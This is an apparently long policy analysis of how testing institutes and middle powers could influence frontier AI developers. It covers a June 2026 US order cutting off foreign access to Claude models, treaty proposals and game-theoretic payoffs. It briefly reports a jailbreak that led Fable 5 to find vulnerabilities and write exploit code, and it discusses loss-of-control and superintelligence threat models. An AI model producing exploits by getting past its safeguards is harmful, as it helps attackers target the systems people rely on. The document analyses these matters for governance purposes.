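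A developer is probably less willing to give testers access when it expects their findings to be expensive. In the earlier bargaining example, a three-month delay cost the developer 30 units. Suppose it could fix a flaw in its safeguards for 1 unit and avoid a scandal that would cost 5. Letting the institute find the flaw would then gain it 4 units. If it instead expected the institute's test to show that the model had crossed a threshold and needed a three-month delay, refusing access could save it 30 units, minus any harm to its reputation. This may help explain why the institute has had more visible success with safeguards.

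However, a developer cannot withdraw a test that an institute has already published. Rivals and academics could use it on any model they can access. The EU's AI Office, which can require access to a model, could also adopt a test designed in Britain or agreed by the international network. If the test became part of the state of the art under the Code of Practice, signatories would find it harder to defend using a weaker one.

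By December 2026, testing institutes had changed three of the five things that states bargain over with developers: the access their own testers have to models, the non-public information developers disclose to them, and the terms of deployment, which now include stronger safeguards. It is still uncertain whether the institutes have influenced how developers set risk thresholds or the level of those thresholds.

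## The American cut-off of foreign access to Claude models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Allied governments protested the order, but none publicly threatened to withhold anything in return. Three months later, the White House asked developers to hold models back from British testers.

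### From the launch to the reversal

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so they could fix their own code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times list of the countries, which includes France, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to join.

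Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners.

The order arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, notes that several accounts call this the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips or other hardware.

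Americans got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

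### What Washington feared and what Anthropic disputed

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. The South China Morning Post reports that the administration also worried about military intelligence users in China and Russia.

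Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. The company said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, also reported that the US government's testers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

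It objected that this order had not come through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, but it did not deny that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a similar assessment, describing the episode as a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool. On this view, the order singled out foreigners mainly because export control was the only power immediately available. If so, the US government wasn't seeking a concession from its allies, and they had nothing obvious to offer it.

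Anthropic responded with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even though the government had taken the company's best models off the market, Anthropic announced no change to its risk thresholds.

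### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced similar pressure two weeks after the order. On 26 June, it said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would at first give its new models only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. It had also told the government who they were. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners.

OpenAI judged that Sol, the most capable of the new models, had not reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The US government delayed Sol's general release even though OpenAI's own framework did not require the company to withhold the model.

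OpenAI could in theory have refused, because the executive order of 2 June had only set out a voluntary system for vetting advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and officials had not finished designing it. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so in terms of the earlier bargaining test, it had good reason to put the probability that Washington would act on a threat close to 100 percent. It complied, but objected that such requests should not become the long-term default.

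### What allied governments tried

The European Commission said on 14 June that it was assessing the practical effects of the cut-off and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but that did not win Britain special treatment.

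The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed with Lutnick a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the partners could be countries or companies. French President Emmanuel Macron also discussed options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

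Macron said he had pleaded forcefully for access. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they were able to switch off access like a light, and promised more money for French AI.

The G7 leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that the summit did not address the use of American and Chinese models in other members' jurisdictions.

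Macron came closest to using a market as leverage when he warned of a loss of confidence, but he did not threaten to exclude American companies. The Netherlands, which joined Pax Silica that month, made no public threat to withhold ASML's machines. A trade case would have taken years, while the order lasted less than three weeks. Trade agreements also commonly allow export restrictions for security reasons.

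American interests probably did more than allied pressure to end the cut-off. The order had also cut off American customers. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted that access would return partly because the controls also covered foreign researchers at American developers, who are crucial to building new models. France may have helped slightly by hosting the summit where President Trump met Amodei. The Next Web reports that Trump's attitude to Anthropic appeared to soften after the meeting.

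### Why dependence weakens a threat

Anthropic wanted to sell its models abroad and had promised some foreign partners access, but it could not keep that promise once the US government intervened. The EU therefore had to negotiate with the White House. Any agreement between a foreign state and an American developer carries the same risk that the US government will stop the developer from keeping it.

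The order also showed that a developer's home government can act much faster than a foreign regulator. Washington stopped two models within hours, while the EU's AI Office had only sent requests for information in its first four months of enforcement. A state that wants an American developer to delay a dangerous model would probably achieve more by persuading Washington, if it can, than by pressing the company.

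A cut-off also reduces the value of the market a state could threaten to close. In the earlier bargaining example, a developer earned 20 units a quarter in one foreign market and would lose 30 by delaying a new model worldwide. If 12 of the 20 units come from a model that Washington then bars from that market, the state can threaten only the other eight. If the developer fully believed the threat, the exclusion would have to last more than eleven months to outweigh the delay, up from four and a half.

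Losing access can cost the state more than it costs the developer, depending on what the state can use instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that businesses in a smaller country pay a developer 2 units a quarter for work worth 10, a net gain of 8. Their best substitute is a model they can download and run for 1 unit.

| Value of the substitute's work | Net gain with the substitute | Country's loss from the cut-off | Developer's lost revenue |
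|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| No substitute | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The country loses more than the developer whenever the substitute's work is worth less than 7 units. The developer also saves the cost of running the model for those customers. If Washington imposes the cut-off, its only share of the 2-unit loss is any lost tax.

The June order was unusually disruptive for the United States because Anthropic had to disconnect Americans as well. A future order might be less so. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. A developer with reliable checks could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans, which would remove one of Washington's main reasons to reverse such an order quickly.

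### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country loses from a cut-off will change as AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), builds four scenarios from two variables: the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

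The article defines "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large gap. The names of the other three suggest which remaining combination each one matches. The table's last column shows the result of the bargaining test for each.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Likely effect on outside leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Grows for states that supply chips or chip-making tools, shrinks for those with only a market |
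| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Similar, but the United States has more time to replace a supplier |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Grows for states with a large market, which can more easily do without the leaders |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Similar, and regulators have more time to act |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, and large amounts of computing power drive the improvement. Developers learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict foreign access, and the article describes the events of June as the beginnings of such a regime. A state that supplies something essential to AI chips could do more damage by withholding it, because each chip would be worth more. But it would also have more to lose if Washington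 retaliated by cutting off its access to models.

Winter-Levy argues that finding leverage in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. The aim is to secure continued access, and a supplier that used its leverage for this might have little left to demand a stricter risk threshold. Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, suggests a more cooperative version, in which middle powers help the United States compete with China and receive access in return. It concedes that ensuring they received it would be hard.

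When competitors' models are almost as capable as the leading developer's, foreign states with large markets have more leverage over that developer's risk threshold. They can more credibly threaten to exclude the developer because their businesses can switch to a competitor. But the threshold also does less to protect the public, since competitors' models can do almost the same harm.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The US government acted as it would in Chokepoint World, but a downloadable Chinese model reproduced the findings that had alarmed US officials. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* likewise describes the period in which American leadership can shape the spread of AI as short and probably shrinking.

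### What open-weight models can and cannot replace

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a government has a copy on its own machines, neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, treats such models as an equaliser for now because they are only months behind the leading models.

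Other models probably made the June cut-off easier to bear. AI Frontiers judged that Europe was not significantly worse off without Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because other models could do most of the work its economy needed, except for some cyberdefence. A model several months behind the newest may be good enough for a company drafting contracts, but a hospital relying on one could fail to repair a flaw before an attacker with a newer model finds it.

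Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models significantly better than reliance on closed ones, but still a form of dependence. A country needs enough chips to run the models, and their foreign developer could keep its next model closed. Anthropic warned that other developers might release models as capable as Mythos Preview without safeguards against misuse.

The Decoder reports that some European researchers want massive joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. An ordinary contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order. An agreement with the US government might have helped if the government had accepted limits on its own powers.

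Open-weight models give a government an alternative to the leading developers' models, but no say over those developers' risk thresholds. Once the country's businesses have switched to open-weight models, a threat to exclude a leading developer has little force, because the developer has few sales there left to lose. The country also remains exposed to the leading developers' models, since someone abroad could use one to attack its hospitals or make a pathogen that crosses its borders.

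Outside states changed none of the five objects of bargaining in June 2026. The US government changed three of these: access to models, deployment terms and disclosure. The companies kept control of the other two, the procedure for setting risk thresholds and the level of those thresholds.

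## Proposals for joint pressure by middle powers

No middle power acting alone got a developer to lower a risk threshold in any of the earlier cases. Several proposals would have middle powers act together. They range from a British plan for an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies, to a treaty to isolate any country that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. The harsher the threat, the more each member could gain by dropping out and making its own deal with the United States.

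### Three proposals

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose the most forceful plan, in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. They warn that middle powers may make a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes to keep its sovereignty if that superpower wins the race to superintelligence. They want these countries to sign a binding treaty instead, which would set red lines for dangerous AI research and a penalty for crossing each one.

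Treaty members would limit exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If non-members' research became more dangerous, members would jointly impose sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. A country could avoid these penalties by joining the treaty and accepting checks on its own research.

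The treaty would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have about a quarter of world GDP but only about 9 percent of the population, so they would need a country like India to join. The population rule would give large developing states some influence over the terms, even if they had no chips or minerals to withhold.

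For the detailed rules, Conjecture and ControlAI suggest a framework like the one drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the 50 MW data centre in the earlier permit example would reach it in about 11 hours. The agreement would limit computing rather than capability, but it would take the decision to stop away from the companies.

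The limit would also need frequent revision. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, after seven months to just over two years, developers could train a model that now needs 10^25 operations within the 10^24 limit.

Forethought proposes a plan in two stages. In the first, middle powers would ensure that cutting off their access to AI models would harm the United States. They might host American developers' data centres in return for guaranteed access to models, buy shares in the companies, and threaten to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead. In the second stage, much later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. American export law weakens the threat to supply China, because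 it already gives Washington ways to block many of those sales, as the dispute over ASML showed.

The second stage applies if the United States is on course to dominate everyone else. Middle powers would first demand a pause or slowdown. They would also demand that any superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Americans might consider this a small sacrifice, since they could still become as rich as they liked.

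But the refusal would have to survive retraining, new laws and even a military attack on the data centres. The United States would have to hand military and political power permanently to an AI, which Forethought admits might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also struggle to verify that it had done so. Forethought suggests starting with smaller demands, such as publishing the behaviour rules for the AI that the US government uses. It does not specify a capability level at which a developer must stop.

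Britain's plan contains no threat. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
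- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- Developers build AI for good purposes, such as medicine, and keep it from people who would misuse it.

Burnham said the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He offered the AI Security Institute's help to companies and other governments. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. The four guardrails do not include a risk threshold, but the proposed standards could.

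| Proposal | Main demand | Threat or offer | Risk threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture and ControlAI | An end to research leading to superintelligence | Trade restrictions, isolation and, in extreme cases, force | Yes, as red lines |
| Forethought | Access to models, then a slowdown and models that refuse to attack middle powers | Chips and support for Washington, or a turn to China | No specific level |
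| Manchester Compact | Human control, openness and independent checks | Help with testing | None so far |

### Leicht's argument against trying

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates should stop using middle powers to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. His premise is that outside regulation of development is failing. The EU is slow, he says, and a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help. He also thinks using a large market to impose rules abroad works best the first time, before companies and governments learn to resist.

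The EU started enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule, and it has made OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice very effective at implementing the Act, but doubts that it produces much more disclosure than California's SB 53. He seems right about the level of thresholds, which enforcement has not visibly changed, but too pessimistic about disclosure.

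His second premise is that no American government, even a Democratic one, will let another country dictate what it does on AI. US diplomacy supports this premise. A White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*).

But Washington might accept limits it had negotiated if they also bound China. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. Leicht's premise is a good objection to coercion, but it is therefore weaker as an objection to an agreement.

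Leicht also argues that safety advocates lose credibility by attempting such pressure. He says opponents in the United States can dismiss them as importing European rules, while in middle powers they seem willing to use their own country's influence for a global mission. He bases this on political judgement rather than polling, and concedes that the worst of the damage has not happened yet.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. American voters may care more about the danger than about who first proposed a remedy, but they might still reject sanctions from Europe or Japan to enforce the same view.

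Finally, Leicht thinks national interest should come first. Criminals may use AI against rich but poorly prepared countries, and American companies may take over work that now provides jobs and tax revenue in other countries. He wants advocates to help governments defend against misuse and plan for economic change. Chatham House has also recommended AI strategies that follow national interests.

Conjecture and ControlAI could reply that avoiding a catastrophe is also a national interest, and that no country can fully protect itself from a model built abroad. A country with its own testers, chip industry and cyber defences is better able both to protect its citizens and to bargain. Leicht accepts that middle powers in a stronger position might once again influence AI development.

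He also concedes that countries with a large role in the chip supply chain have "real leverage". He calls using it "economically suicidal" but thinks they might if the next few years went badly enough. This weakens his claim that outside influence is unrealistic, because using the leverage then depends partly on how much economic harm a government will accept, and it might accept more in an emergency than the Dutch would in a trade dispute.

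### Why each member has a reason to leave

Leicht's main objection to the Conjecture and ControlAI plan is that it offers members no safe way out and large rewards for defecting. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose five middle powers threaten to withhold chip supplies unless Washington makes its developers adopt a stricter threshold. The threat works only if all five hold firm. Each gains 7 if it works, and each state that holds firm loses 3 to American retaliation.

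Washington offers a separate deal, such as guaranteed access to the best models, to any state that leaves the coalition. The deal is worth 6 if the other four states are still holding firm, because Washington badly needs to break the coalition. If all five want a deal, Washington can offer much less, and each deal is worth 1.

| One state's choice | The other four hold firm | The other four take deals |
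|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | 4 | −3 |
| Take a separate deal | 6 | 1 |

Each state does better by taking a deal, whatever the others do, so all five end up with 1 when they could have had 4.

A penalty of more than 2 for leaving would make a member better off holding firm as long as the others did. But the remaining members would have to impose it on a former ally while Washington was retaliating against them, and if every member had taken a deal, nobody would be left to impose it.

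The 20 percent rule lets a state sign the treaty without entering a confrontation that too few others have joined, but it does not stop Washington from approaching members one at a time after the confrontation begins.

### What a serious incident would change

If an AI system causes a disaster and each state then values success at 12 instead of 7, the payoff when all five hold firm rises from 4 to 9, which is more than the 6 from a separate deal. The states no longer need to be punished into cooperating, but they still need to trust one another, because a state that holds firm alone loses 3.

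With these payoffs, a state should hold firm if it sees more than a 57 percent chance that all four others will hold firm too. If it thinks each of them decides independently, it must be about 87 percent sure of each one. In a coalition of ten, it would need to be about 94 percent sure of each of the other nine. A few chip suppliers might therefore hold together more easily than a broad treaty, if they controlled enough of the supply.

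Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. But a crisis could make separate deals more attractive. After a cyberattack, a government might urgently want the American models that find software flaws. If that raised the value of a deal from 6 to 10, leaving the coalition would again be worth more than holding firm. When Washington cut off foreign access to two Claude models in June 2026, its allies asked for exemptions and trusted-partner status rather than forming a coalition against it.

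Britain's recent experience was milder than the disaster in the example. Shortly before Burnham's announcement, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with help from AI tools. Burnham said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His government has put another £500 million into testing models and strengthening defences, and it wants an international agreement. It has not threatened to withhold anything from a developer or from Washington.

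### Whether the superpowers might stop out of self-interest

Middle powers would need less leverage if the United States and China had their own reasons to stop. Roussel and colleagues use a two-state model to find out when they would. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Winning safely has a payoff of 1. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, which reduces both states' payoffs by *C*. The 15 percent is an assumption based on surveys of researchers.

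Suppose the two states are equally advanced and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82 percent under the model's low setting for technological uncertainty. Its expected gain is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

This is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 1.6. A state that considers losing control more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good will therefore keep to a pause if its rival does. By the same formulas, it will pause while its rival races only if *C* is above 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also describes the race as a problem of trust.

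| Conditions for two equal states | Keeps a joint pause if *C* is above | Pauses alone if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A large lead can make agreement harder. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both states act alike, and *C* is 2. If uncertainty is low and the winner takes all, the leader pauses but the other state races, because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

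The model does not include middle powers, but their pressure can be represented as a penalty for racing. If *C* is 1 and the states are equal, both would race under the first row's conditions. A penalty of just over 7 percent of the value of a safe win would keep each state in a joint pause. If both were already racing, the penalty would have to exceed about 22 percent to make one stop first. Joint pressure would therefore preserve a pause more easily than start one.

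Middle powers may be unable to inflict anything close to a 7 percent loss, and a superpower might tolerate even that if the prize is permanent dominance. Conjecture and ControlAI recognise this problem and want the coalition to act early, because a superpower that believed victory was close might accept complete economic isolation.

The model's most generous assumption is that a pause removes all danger and still lets one state win safely. A pause would look less attractive if researchers never learned to control superintelligence, because neither state would win the prize. The model also treats each country as a single actor that decides once. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more competitors would make a stable pause less likely.

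Verification is another difficulty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept enough monitoring, and warns that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Barnett adds that a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may need only a few to run, and that nobody could prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted.

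Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing surveys, summits and new testing institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how large either superpower thinks *C* is. Two of the paper's authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The model suggests that a moratorium is possible but does not show that one is close.

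### Why Britain needs Washington and Beijing

Britain's plan involves no penalties, so it depends on this kind of self-interest. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead an effort to prevent a loss of control of AI but needs the United States and China to take part. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a more useful forum than a group of middle powers.

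The G20 agrees its statements by consensus, which gives any member a way to weaken a text. However, SDG Action's *Can the G20 bridge a fractured world?* argues that one member finds it hard to stop a topic that has gathered momentum. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the summit, and the other leaders adopted a declaration that covered responsible AI governance, according to SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*. Britain could perhaps get a Manchester Compact adopted without American support too, but it would then put little pressure on American developers.

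Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Britain has presented itself as an honest broker. That role would be hard to combine with threats. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has also decided to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. It will therefore start negotiating without a domestic rule that developers must already meet.

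The best opportunity for a coalition of middle powers may come from the developers themselves. Burnham said that people in the leading companies had told him intervention was needed because progress was accelerating. A company loses less from a delay when its rivals face the same demand. A company that already wanted the delay might not need to be threatened, but it would need confidence that its American and Chinese rivals would wait too.

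By early December 2026, none of these proposals had moved any of the five objects of bargaining.
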